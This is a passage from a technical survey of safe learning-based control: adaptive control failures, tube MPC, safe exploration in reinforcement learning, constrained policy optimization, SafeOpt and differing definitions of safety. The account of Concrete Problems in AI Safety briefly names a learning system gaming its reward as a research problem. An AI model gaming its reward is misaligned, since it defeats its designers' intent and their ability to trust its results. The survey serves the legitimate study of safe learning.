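The deviation can no longer rest at zero because d keeps pushing it away. It stays near d/(k − a), which is never zero, so the gain keeps rising indefinitely, roughly as the cube root of time. In these equations the rise is harmless and even shrinks the deviation, but a real system also has fast dynamics that the equations leave out. If the command passes through an amplifier and a motor, each with a lag of 0.1 time units, and a = 1, any gain above 16.2 produces a growing oscillation. With d and g both equal to 1, the gain reaches that level after roughly 1,150 time units, and for most of that time the system appears to improve steadily. The oscillation then increases x², which makes the gain rise even faster.

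Rohrs and colleagues made this weakness widely known with papers in 1982 and 1985. They found that unmodelled fast dynamics could destabilise the standard adaptive schemes, and their simulations showed parameters drifting under a disturbance. The schemes' stability proofs were correct, but they assumed that the only unknowns were a set of constants.

Engineers responded by changing the adaptation rule. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough to be the work of the disturbance. Projection holds each parameter within a range fixed in advance. Leakage continually pulls the parameters back towards zero. In the example, with a, g and d all equal to 1, they give these results:

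| Repair | Change to the rule | Final gain | Remaining deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | adapt only while the deviation exceeds 0.1 | 11 | 0.10 |
| Projection | stop the gain at 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| Leakage | dk/dt = x² − 0.01k | 5.3 | 0.23 |

All three methods keep the gain below 16.2, but each depends on a choice that could go wrong. Halving the width of the dead zone would let the gain reach 21, so the engineer needs some idea of the size of the disturbance. The ceiling for projection must lie above a and below the gain at which the neglected dynamics dominate. Leakage needs neither figure, but even without a disturbance it lets the gain fall to a and leaves a steady deviation of 0.1.

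Vernade and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, arguing that projection and leakage keep the parameters bounded but the remaining error may depend on unknown quantities. They cite a recent method, deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, that makes the error arbitrarily small even when the parameters are very uncertain. Machine-learning researchers also use leakage, which they call regularisation. In both fields it amounts to penalising the squared size of the parameters.

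### When the data say too little

A self-tuning regulator can also go wrong without any disturbance, because good control produces uninformative data. In the earlier example, the next state is x + u, each step has a cost of x² + u², and the best controller is u = −0.618x. Suppose a regulator estimates that the next state is 1.771x + 2u. The best controller for those estimates is u = −0.771x, and the regulator predicts that the next state will be (1.771 − 2 × 0.771)x, or 0.229x. The real system moves to (1 − 0.771)x, which is also 0.229x. Because every prediction is correct, the estimates never change, and the regulator's cost stays about 4 percent above the minimum. Becker and colleagues proved in 1985 that an adaptive controller's estimates can converge to false values with positive probability.

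The condition that rules this out is persistent excitation. Let φ be the vector of measurements used for estimation, here (x, u). The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that

Σ φφᵀ ≥ αI

over every window of T steps, where I is the identity matrix. In other words, the data must keep varying in every direction by at least a fixed amount. With u = −0.771x, every data point lies on a single line, and the data reveal only the combination a − 0.771b. Adding a varying command or a little deliberate noise to u would separate a from b. For the standard schemes, persistent excitation is both necessary and sufficient for the estimates to converge to the true values.

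Excitation also protects against disturbances. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the original adaptation rule, without any of the repairs, keeps everything bounded if the excitation is strong enough compared with the disturbance. If the excitation is too weak, the system can suffer bursting. The estimates drift unnoticed while the output is quiet, until they produce an unstable controller. The output then swings widely, the swings supply informative data, the estimates recover, and the drift begins again. Annaswamy and Fradkov expect the same bursting from a neural-network controller that engineers train thoroughly on one system and then leave running after the system changes. When they wrote, nobody had shown how to guarantee stability in that case.

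Excitation also disturbs the system that engineers are trying to hold steady. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 in his theory of dual control. A control action on an uncertain system has to probe the system to learn about it, but also has to be cautious while the uncertainty lasts. Reinforcement-learning researchers later called much the same conflict the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

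In principle, dynamic programming finds the best compromise. Bellman proposed adding the controller's uncertainty about the parameters to the state. The value of an action then includes the value of what it reveals, so the optimal policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. But this makes the state very large. For the running robot with six joints, a linear model with 12 state variables and six motors has 216 unknown coefficients, and the enlarged state must describe the uncertainty in all of them. Matni and colleagues trace modern reinforcement learning back to the approximations researchers developed to get round this problem.

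Most adaptive controllers avoid the issue because they can bring the error to zero without identifying the system, as the proof above shows. But much of the classical theory describes only what happens eventually. More recent work, some of it using tools from machine learning, bounds the regret, which is the total extra cost compared with a controller that knew the system from the start. For linear systems with quadratic costs, Matni and colleagues report that certainty-equivalent control achieves, with high probability, a regret proportional to the square root of the running time if the initial estimates are accurate enough. A run 100 times longer then has only ten times the regret. These bounds apply to the cost and do not guarantee that the state stays within limits.

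### Robust control and the tube

In robust control, the engineer designs one controller for the worst case within the stated bound and does not adapt it. If a in the earlier example lies between −1 and 3, the fixed controller u = −4x always stabilises the system. A disturbance no larger than D then leaves a deviation of at most D. If a is −1, the controller uses much more control effort than necessary, and if a is 5, it fails to stabilise the system. According to Brunke and colleagues, robust control is largely limited to systems that are linear, or linear apart from a term of known maximum size.

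A stable controller may still break a limit on the state, such as the edge of a lane. Model predictive control (MPC) includes such limits directly. At each step it uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions that respects the limits, applies the first action, and plans again from the new state. Errors in the model make the plan less reliable, so engineers leave a margin for error, which they usually calculate with tube MPC.

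A car must stay within 100 centimetres of the centre of its lane. At each step the wind can push it up to 10 centimetres sideways, and a steering correction removes half of any deviation from the planned path. In the worst case the deviation adds up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20 centimetres, so the car stays inside a tube extending 20 centimetres either side of the planned path. Planning a path within 80 centimetres of the centre therefore keeps the car within its 100-centimetre limit.

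The steering limit also needs a margin, because the correction may use up to 10 centimetres of sideways movement per step. If the car can move 50 centimetres sideways per step, the plan may use only 40. Each plan must also end in a safe set, a region where a known, simple controller can keep the car within its limits from then on. At the next step, the rest of the old plan, extended by the simple controller, is still valid, so the planner always has at least one plan it can use.

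This gives a hard constraint, level III in the scheme of Brunke and colleagues, provided the model's error stays within the stated bound and a first plan exists. It also makes the controller cautious. If the wind could push the car 50 centimetres at each step, the tube would extend 100 centimetres on either side of the plan, and the plan would have to stay in the exact centre of the lane.

### Learning inside the tube

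Data can make the tube narrower. In robust adaptive MPC, the controller starts with a range for each unknown parameter and discards values that the measurements rule out. Suppose a steering command moves the car by b times the intended distance, with b somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The controller orders a move of 40 centimetres and the car moves 38. The wind can shift the car by at most 10 centimetres either way, so the command itself produced between 28 and 48, and b must lie between 0.7 and 1.2. This one measurement halves the range, so the controller can narrow the tube. As long as the bound on the wind holds, the true value stays in the range and the constraint remains hard during learning. Small commands are much less informative. After an order to move 5 centimetres, the wind would leave b uncertain by 2 either way, which is more than the width of the original range.

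This approach requires a model with a known form and a few unknown numbers. To learn an unknown function, such as the effect of air resistance at different speeds, engineers can use a neural network and still keep the hard constraint. One design described by Brunke and colleagues uses a fixed linear model with a bounded error to determine the tube, and uses the learned model only to choose the best plan the tube permits. If the network is wrong, the car drives less well but stays in its lane. But the margin never shrinks, however much the network learns.

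Other designs set the margin from the learned model. Many use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction with a measure of its uncertainty. The planner uses the predictions as its model and widens the tube where the uncertainty is greater. The guarantee becomes probabilistic (level II), because the true behaviour lies within the estimated uncertainty only with high probability. It also becomes harder to calculate. If the model is nonlinear, uncertainty that starts as a bell curve does not stay one over several planning steps, so engineers approximate its shape. Some also hold the uncertainty fixed over the whole plan so that planning is fast enough. Brunke and colleagues warn that these approximations can lead to constraint violations. Another option is to train a neural network to predict the edges of the tube directly, but the predicted tube may be too narrow if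 the training data miss situations that the system later meets.

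## How did machine learning and robotics take up safe exploration?

Control engineers started with a stability requirement and added learning to it, whereas machine-learning researchers started with learners that had no safety requirement. The researchers first questioned the learners' objective, because a policy with a high average reward can still lead to disaster in rare cases. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed ranking policies by their worst possible outcome instead. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, retell his example. Apart from a later reward that is the same for both, one policy earns 311 on average but may earn only 44, while another always earns 310. A learner that maximizes average reward would choose the first policy, while one using Heger's criterion would choose the second.

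Heger changed the Q-learning update to match:

Q̂(s, a) ← min[ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

Heger's method has to start with a high estimate of each action's value, because the estimate can only fall and never recovers from a bad outcome. An action that yields a reward of 100 except for one time in a million, when it yields 0, will eventually rank below an action that always yields 1. Unlike robust control, the method sets no bound on the disturbance, so every outcome counts, however unlikely. García and Fernández report that when Gaskett tried the method in a simulated world with a cliff, it proved extremely pessimistic. The method also doesn't make the learning itself safe, since the learner has to experience the worst outcome before it can avoid it.

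### Restricting the actions

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restricted the learner's actions without changing its objective. They used a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory, and allowed only actions that lower it. Suppose L is positive everywhere outside a goal region, and every available action either reaches the region or lowers L by at least Δ. If L starts at 2 and Δ is 0.1, the system reaches the goal within 20 steps, and L never rises above 2 on the way. This holds however the learner chooses among these actions, even at random.

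Their first test was a simulated pendulum that must swing from hanging to upright. The motor supplies less than a quarter of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it has to build up energy by swinging back and forth. On their scale the energy is 0 when the pendulum hangs still and 2 when it balances upright, so they set L to 2 minus the energy. Energy changes at a rate equal to speed times torque, which means that pushing in the direction of motion always adds some. The safest learner chose once a second between a strong and a weak push in that direction. Other learners could also push steadily one way, or had only such pushes. Perkins and Barto ran each version 25 times, stopping any trial after 900 steps:

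| Actions available | First ten tests that reached the goal | Average time in last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes with the motion only | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Pushes with the motion and constant pushes | 96% | 19.8 s | ran out of time |
| Constant pushes only | 82% | 19.5 s | ran out of time |
| Constant pushes and a standard balancing controller | 50% | 18.7 s | ran out of time |

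In the first three versions, the motor stopped adding energy at 2 and the pendulum coasted upright. The fourth version, which used the least prior knowledge, began worst but ended fastest. It ended fastest because the quickest way up includes pushing against the motion to turn the pendulum round sooner. The safest learner could not do this, since it briefly removes energy, and ended about 12 percent slower. The second row shows that adding safe actions is not enough if the learner can still choose others. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a suitable Lyapunov function may be hard to find, although one follows from the physics of a pendulum.

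### Error states and the way back

Some systems have no convenient energy function but do have states to avoid. A chemical plant, for example, may explode if its pressure passes a threshold. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argued that the reward should measure the plant's yield, and that it seems wrong for the same reward to account for an explosion that could kill people. They called the states to avoid error states, defined a policy's risk as the probability of ever entering one, and looked for the policy with the highest reward whose risk was at most ω.

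Geibel and Wysotzki's problem is a CMDP in which entering an error state has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and nothing else has a cost. The total cost of a run is therefore 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of an error. Most earlier work on risk had looked at the variance of the total reward or at its worst outcomes. Geibel and Wysotzki found that variance may not reflect the danger at all, because a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible need not have a higher variance than one that heads for the goal.

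Geibel and Wysotzki's learner estimates the value V and the risk ρ separately, and maximises ξV − ρ. It starts with ξ at 0, which gives the least risky policy, and raises ξ until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit ω. The weight ξ is the inverse of the Lagrange multiplier that Beutler and Ross used, but Geibel and Wysotzki use one fixed policy instead of a random mixture of two. They tested the method on a grid of 36 squares where 21 percent of moves go in an unintended direction, with a risk limit of 13 percent. The policy with the highest value exceeded the limit from two squares. The learner stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy that stayed within the limit from every square except the error states.

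However, the learner has to enter error states repeatedly to estimate the risk, as García and Fernández objected in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012).

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens wanted a learner that could explore a gas turbine without ever damaging it. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008) calls a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. The learner has to stay out of supercritical states, even though they may look harmless.

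Their simplified turbine shows why. More fuel gives more power, but the combustion chamber hums, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step the humming is multiplied by twice the fuel level, and the controller can change the fuel level by only 0.05. Suppose the fuel is at 0.9 and the humming at 1. The reward is high, but even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step from now on, the humming grows by factors of 1.7, 1.6, 1.5 and so on, passing the fatal threshold before peaking at 9.8.

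Hans and colleagues used a backup policy and a safety function to prevent this. The backup policy leads the system back to familiar, safe states, and a plant's existing controller can serve as the backup policy if it is safe. The safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the learner took a given action and then handed over to the backup policy. The learner tries an action only if this estimate is acceptable, and it explores outwards in stages from its starting state. The backup policy has the same role as the simple controller at the end of each plan in tube MPC. In the simulation, the learner never caused a fatal transition and collected enough data to learn a policy that performed as well as the optimal one. With a backup policy learned from a short demonstration of 324 steps, it explored a smaller area because it judged some safe actions to be unsafe.

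Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a more general requirement, that the learner should be able to return to its starting state. Standard exploration algorithms assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't undo a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if the learner, when recalled at a random time, can return with probability at least δ.

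Under this definition, safety is a property of whole policies, not single states or actions. If an action has a 2 percent chance of stranding a robot each time, taking it five times leaves a 90.4 percent chance of getting home, and taking it six times leaves 88.6 percent. With δ at 0.9, a policy may therefore take the action five times but not six. The learner must also know the way back. If it knows that either the left or the right path leads home, but not which, and the wrong choice is irreversible, the learner is not safe.

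Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely. They replaced the condition with a stricter one that can be checked efficiently. The learner first computes the best way home from every state, subtracting a penalty wherever an action's effect is uncertain. It then solves a CMDP, using the linear program over state-action frequencies, to explore as much as possible while keeping the estimated chance of return above δ.

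They tested this on a height map of a real area of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1, with a simulated rover that could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5. Their measure of exploration was the reduction in uncertainty about the terrain, in units of entropy:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty after 15,000 steps |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

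The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon drove into a crater and could not get out. A safety constraint therefore improved the rover's exploration, whereas it slowed exploration with the pendulum, which could always try again.

### From a scattered literature to AI safety

By 2015 there was enough of this work for García and Fernández to divide it into two branches. The first changes the objective. It includes worst-case criteria, such as Heger's. It also includes criteria that weigh reward against risk, where they place Geibel and Wysotzki, and constrained criteria, where they place Moldovan and Abbeel. The second branch keeps the objective and changes how the learner explores, either by giving it outside knowledge or by using a measure of risk to guide it. Outside knowledge may be a good starting policy, a set of demonstrations or advice from a teacher. For example, the winner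 of a 2009 helicopter control competition started from neural networks that copied error-free controllers.

García and Fernández note that the branches overlap, because changing a learner's objective also changes how it explores. Moldovan and Abbeel's constraint, for instance, exists only to govern exploration. The division still helps an engineer choose a method, because a learner that begins with no knowledge needs some from outside to be safe from the start, whatever its objective.

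*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought safe exploration to a different audience. It dealt with accidents in machine learning generally and listed safe exploration as one of five research problems. The other four were avoiding side effects, preventing a system from gaming its reward, supervising it with a reasonable amount of human effort, and keeping it reliable when conditions change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes the paper's definition of an accident, in which a designer had a certain task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. This definition covers a robot that breaks itself while learning, as well as a far more capable system that does harm while trying something new. The paper therefore put a practical problem in robot learning on the same agenda as worries about advanced AI. Researchers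 soon cited it as a reason for their work, and OpenAI later built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with safety costs.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

By then neural networks had replaced tables, and the older methods were hard to apply to them. A linear program needs a list of states, and the states of a simulated robot with 100 continuous measurements can't be listed. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Moldovan and Abbeel on the need for safe exploration, and uses Altman's CMDP as its model. Its algorithm, CPO, trains a neural-network policy and tries to keep it within a cost limit after every update, not only at the end of training.

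An update begins with running the current policy and recording the results. From these, CPO estimates how the reward and the cost would change if it adjusted the network's parameters slightly. It then looks for the change Δθ that solves:

maximise g · Δθ

subject to c + b · Δθ ≤ 0

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and c is the current cost minus the budget, so it is negative when the policy is under budget. The second line is the linearised cost constraint, which treats cost as if it changed in a straight line. The third line is the trust region. H measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities, and δ limits how much those probabilities can change, because the estimates are reliable only near the current policy.

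Suppose a policy has two parameters that raise the reward equally, and the trust region is a circle of radius 1. Without a cost constraint, the best step is (0.71, 0.71). If the first parameter also raises the cost by 1 per unit and only 0.5 of the budget is left, the best step becomes (0.5, 0.87), which uses all of the remaining budget and reduces the gain in reward by about 3 percent. CPO then checks the step against the recorded data and shortens it if the estimated cost is still too high.

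Sometimes the policy is so far over budget that no step in the trust region would bring it back. In the example, a step can lower the cost by at most 1, so this happens if the policy is over by 1.5. CPO then takes a recovery step, which moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the cost fastest, here (−1, 0), regardless of the reward. The next update starts 0.5 over budget, which an ordinary step can remove.

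The guarantee is approximate for several reasons. A finite number of runs gives only rough gradients, and the real cost does not change in a straight line. The estimates also come from the states that the old policy visited, while the new policy may visit others. Achiam and colleagues bound the error from this last source. If CPO solves the problem exactly before linearising it, the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

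d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where d is the budget and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep to the budget every time, but its steps are too small to be practical. Even a perfect update would only limit an average, which is level I in the scheme of Brunke and colleagues.

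In practice CPO did much better than its bound guaranteed. Achiam and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks. In one, a point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid were rewarded for running in a circle but had to stay within an area narrower than the circle. In the other, the point and the four-legged robot collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit through most of the training. They compared it with a method that gradually raises a Lagrange multiplier while the policy exceeds the limit. That method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it earlier in training. When the four-legged robot learned to run, after about 350 updates, its cost jumped before the multiplier had risen enough to compensate. CPO avoids this lag by computing a new multiplier at every update.

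A fixed penalty did worse. The four-legged robot ignored the constraint when the penalty's weight was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5. Brown and colleagues had the same problem with their telephone link almost twenty years earlier.

### Enlarging a known safe region

All these experiments ran in simulation. A real robot may not survive one bad trial, so roboticists needed a method that could rule out an action without trying it. Such a method must assume something about how results at one setting relate to those at another.

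Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used an algorithm called SafeOpt to tune a flying drone. It assumes that similar controller gains perform similarly. A Gaussian process predicts the performance of each untested setting, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that grows with the distance from settings already tested. SafeOpt treats a setting a as safe only if

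μ(a) − 2σ(a) ≥ J_min

where J_min is the lowest acceptable performance. Suppose J_min is 0. A setting near the starting one has a predicted performance of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its lower bound is 1 and the robot may try it. A more distant setting has a prediction of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so its lower bound is −0.5 and it is off limits. The trial of the nearer setting goes well, and the prediction for the distant one becomes 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Its lower bound is now 0.4, and the safe region has grown.

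SafeOpt selects from the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region. It tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. The drone had to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm had to choose among 10,000 combinations of two gains, including some that would crash the drone. It started from gains that flew stably but badly. In 30 five-second trials, it found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no trial fell below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which has no safe region, would have begun with a combination that makes the drone unstable.

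The drone learned on real flights, with a level II guarantee. But it had only two numbers to learn, and other controllers kept it stable in every other direction. The researchers also had to specify beforehand how quickly performance could change from one setting to the next, and the guarantee depends on that assumption. If performance drops more sharply than they assumed, SafeOpt may classify a dangerous setting as safe.

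Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method from single settings to sequences of actions. Their simulated rover enters only places that it predicts are safe and that it can return from, as Moldovan and Abbeel required, but their method needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) then combined the confidence bounds with a Lyapunov function. Perkins and Barto had to know in advance which actions lower the function. In the 2017 method, the learner uses a Gaussian process to learn the system's dynamics, and counts an action as safe if it would lower the Lyapunov function even in the worst case within the confidence bounds.

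The learner starts with a policy that works in a small region around the target. Suppose that at the edge of a larger region the Lyapunov function is 6, and the model predicts that the policy will bring it to 5.2, give or take 1. The next value could be 6.2, which is above 6, so the learner cannot yet include that edge. It takes measurements where it is least certain, choosing only actions that keep the system inside the current region. Once the uncertainty shrinks to 0.5, the next value is at most 5.7. If every other state in the larger region passes the same test, that region becomes the new safe one. The learner then improves the policy and repeats the process.

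In a simulation, this used 50 measurements to enlarge the region within which a neural-network policy could balance a pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. But the experiment did not fully meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem's confidence bounds were so wide that learning would have been slow, so Berkenkamp and colleagues used narrower ones that hold for each state separately, not for all states together. The method also checks the states on a grid, which is easy for a pendulum with two state variables but not for the running robot in Vernade and colleagues' example.

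Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the grid by checking only the path ahead. Their controller computes confidence bounds around each planned path and requires every plan to end in a known safe set, much like tube MPC. They too tested it only in simulation, on a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole.

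### Real robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on real robots uses much larger machines, but it often keeps the risky part of learning off the hardware. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the approach of CPO and bounds constraint violations throughout training if the first policy is safe. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks to that bound. The method can also limit the probability that a whole run breaks a constraint, as well as the average cost. Policies trained in simulation worked without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The bound covers only the simulated training, so its value on the real robot depends on the simulator's accuracy.

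Other roboticists leave safety out of the training. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) argues that strict limits during training can slow learning and cannot account for new requirements, such as an obstacle that the robot first sees after deployment. It instead adds a safety filter that adjusts the trained policy's commands in real time, and reports tests on a Kinova arm and a Unitree H1 humanoid. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues had earlier put a similar correction inside the policy in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018).

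Some robots learn by practising in the real world, as Hu and colleagues' two-armed robot did in 2025. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers CMDPs and protective filters for this purpose but finds that they often need complicated equipment, such as a second robot to supervise the first. It instead uses simple geometric rules to keep the robot safe, and the robot replays part of a successful demonstration when it stops making progress. This makes practice on hardware easier to set up, but the rules are heuristics with no stated probability of avoiding damage.

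## Do the fields mean the same thing by safety, stability and robustness?

A telephone link that overloads one thousandth of the time can be within its contract. A car that hits something one thousandth of the time is not safe. An engineer can write both limits as constraints on an MDP, which makes it easy to overlook how different they are. Some of the fields' other terms translate directly, but many match only in part:

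| Idea | Communications | Control | Machine learning | Robotics | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for acting | scheduling or admission policy | controller | policy | controller or policy | Full |
| Chance events | arrivals, fading channels | disturbance | transition probabilities | disturbance, sensor noise | Partial: control engineers may know only a bound, without probabilities |
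| Score | throughput, revenue, power | stage cost | reward | task cost or reward | Full, apart from sign and discounting |
| Limit on an average | quality of service | soft constraint | cost budget | soft constraint | Partial: a soft constraint may have a penalty but no budget |
| Limit at every step | link capacity, buffer size | state or input constraint | instantaneous constraint | joint limit, collision constraint | Partial: some versions allow exceptions of probability zero |
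| Price of a violation | virtual queue | Lagrange multiplier | Lagrange multiplier, penalty weight | penalty weight | Partial: a penalty weight usually stays fixed |
| Permitted region | capacity region | control invariant set | safe states | collision-free states with room to stop | Partial: a capacity region contains traffic rates, not states |
| Lyapunov function | measure of backlog | proof of stability | proof of stability, or bound on future cost | proof of stability | Partial: three different claims |
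| Stable | backlog stays bounded on average | state stays near a target | training makes steady progress | robot keeps its balance | Poor |
| Robust | works without traffic statistics | works for every disturbance within a bound | works when conditions change | works outside the simulator | Partial: often only the control version has a guarantee |

### What "safe" can mean for a cart

Suppose a cart should stay on one side of a line. In every run of 1,000 steps, cart A spends exactly 20 steps past the line, and the timing varies so that it has a 2 percent chance of being there at any given step. Cart A meets a budget of 25 expected steps past the line and a chance constraint that requires it to be on the correct side with at least 95 percent probability at each step, but it breaks the hard constraint of never crossing the line in every run.

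Cart A meets the chance constraint only because it crosses the line at different times in different runs. If it crossed at steps 500 to 519 of every run, it would still meet the budget, but it would violate the chance constraint because its probability of being on the right side at step 500 would be zero.

Cart B stays on the right side throughout 98 percent of runs and spends the other 2 percent entirely past the line. It has the same average as cart A and the same chance of a violation at each step. Other constraints separate the two:

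| Constraint | Cart A | Cart B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 25 steps past the line on average | met | met |
| 95% chance of being safe at each step | met | met |
| 95% chance that the whole run is safe | broken | met |
| At most 25 steps past the line in every run | met | broken |
| Never past the line | broken in every run | broken in 2% of runs |

An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that a limit on average damage can allow individual runs to far exceed it. Moving left earns a reward of 1 and does 1 unit of damage, while moving right ends both. If no run may exceed 5 units of damage, the best policy moves left five times and then right. If only the average may not exceed 5, the policy in the experiment moves left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average, but under the second a sixth of runs have no damage, a third have more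 than 5 units, and about one in 38 has at least 20. The first policy also meets the average limit, but the learner has no reason to prefer it under that limit.

### Converting one constraint into another

Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), compared seven ways of writing a safety constraint. They call one constraint transformable into another if both permit the same policies, and call the replacement a conservative approximation if it permits fewer. Their main results are these:

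| Original constraint | Replacement | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to unsafe states | Expected budget | None: charge 1 per visit |
| Expected budget | Limit on expected cost at each step | The limits depend on the policy |
| Budget that every run must meet | Hard limit at each step | The limits depend on the run so far |
| Hard limit that stays constant | Hard limit that may change | None |
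| Chance that the whole run is safe | Expected budget | Rules out some acceptable policies |

The drawback in the second row is easy to underestimate. Suppose the budget is 1 over two steps, and two acceptable policies use it all, one on the first step and the other on the second. Fixed limits that permit both policies must allow a cost of 1 at each step, so they also permit a total of 2. Wachi and colleagues avoid this by setting each limit to the budget that the policy is expected to have left, but those limits depend on the policy, so an engineer cannot write them down in advance.

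Fixed limits are possible if the engineer accepts more caution. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid with obstacles. Each entry into an obstacle square counted as 1, and the expected total could not exceed 5 over at most 200 steps. Dividing that limit equally allows 0.025 per step, so the vehicle can never enter an obstacle on purpose, even to avoid a long detour. The policies that met such limits were safe but hardly better than the cautious policy they started from.

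When every run must stay within a budget, the learner can track how much is left. If cart A has used 24 of its 25 steps, it has one left, and after that it must stay behind the line. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and makes the cost infinite once the budget runs out. A policy with a finite cost then stays within the budget with probability 1. In practice it uses a large finite penalty, which usually approximates the infinite one well but may fail in some settings.

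The last row relies on the fact that the chance of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. Limiting the expected number of violating steps to 0.05 therefore guarantees at least a 95 percent chance of a safe run. But this limit would reject cart B, whose average of 20 is 400 times too high, even though 98 percent of its runs are safe. Limiting the average chance of a violation per step to 5 percent is far too weak, since cart A meets that limit without a single safe run. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that, in general, limiting such an average is necessary but not sufficient for safety, and adds a margin to make it sufficient.

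Researchers still convert the constraint because a budget is easier to learn from. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, training directly on a whole-run constraint tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse. The robot experiments instead used a budget that divided the permitted risk over the steps. They also discounted later costs, which worked better but weakens the guarantee. By the paper's formula, if the permitted risk is 5 percent over 1,000 steps, a discount factor of 0.999 raises the bound on the risk to 8.6 percent. With a factor of 0.99, the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

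A limit on average cost can be converted exactly into a limit on the probability of an unsafe run by adding information to the state. Chow and colleagues add one bit that records whether the system has already entered a hazardous region, and they assign a cost of 1 to the first entry only. The average cost then equals the probability of an unsafe run, as with Geibel and Wysotzki's error states. Cart B's average cost falls from 20 to 0.02, within the budget of 0.05. The bit is unnecessary if an unsafe state can occur only once per run, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves for a discounted version of the constraint.

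None of the survey's conversions turns a constraint on an average into one that must hold with probability 1. The two are equivalent when the budget is zero, because costs are never negative and cannot cancel out. But trials alone cannot establish that the average is zero. For example, a cart that fails in 0.3 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

### Three uses of "Lyapunov"

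In control, a Lyapunov function proves stability because it never rises along a trajectory. Vernade and colleagues point out that in linear systems with quadratic costs, the optimal cost-to-go is a Lyapunov function. In the earlier example with x′ = x + u, the cost-to-go is 1.618x² and the best controller moves the state from 1 to 0.382. The cost-to-go falls from 1.618 to 0.236, a drop of 1.382, which equals the cost of that step. Every step from a nonzero state has a positive cost, so the cost-to-go keeps falling and the state approaches zero.

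Network engineers use a Lyapunov function to measure how much data is waiting. Neely (2010), in *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization*, takes half the weighted sum of the squared queue lengths:

L(Q) = ½ Σ wₖ Qₖ²

The drift is the expected change in L over one time slot. The queues are stable if, whatever has happened so far,

drift ≤ B − ε Σ |Qₖ|

for some positive constants B and ε, provided that the changes in the queues are not too wild. The average backlog is then at most B/ε. Unlike the control version, L may rise while the queues are short, and the queues need not settle at any particular length.

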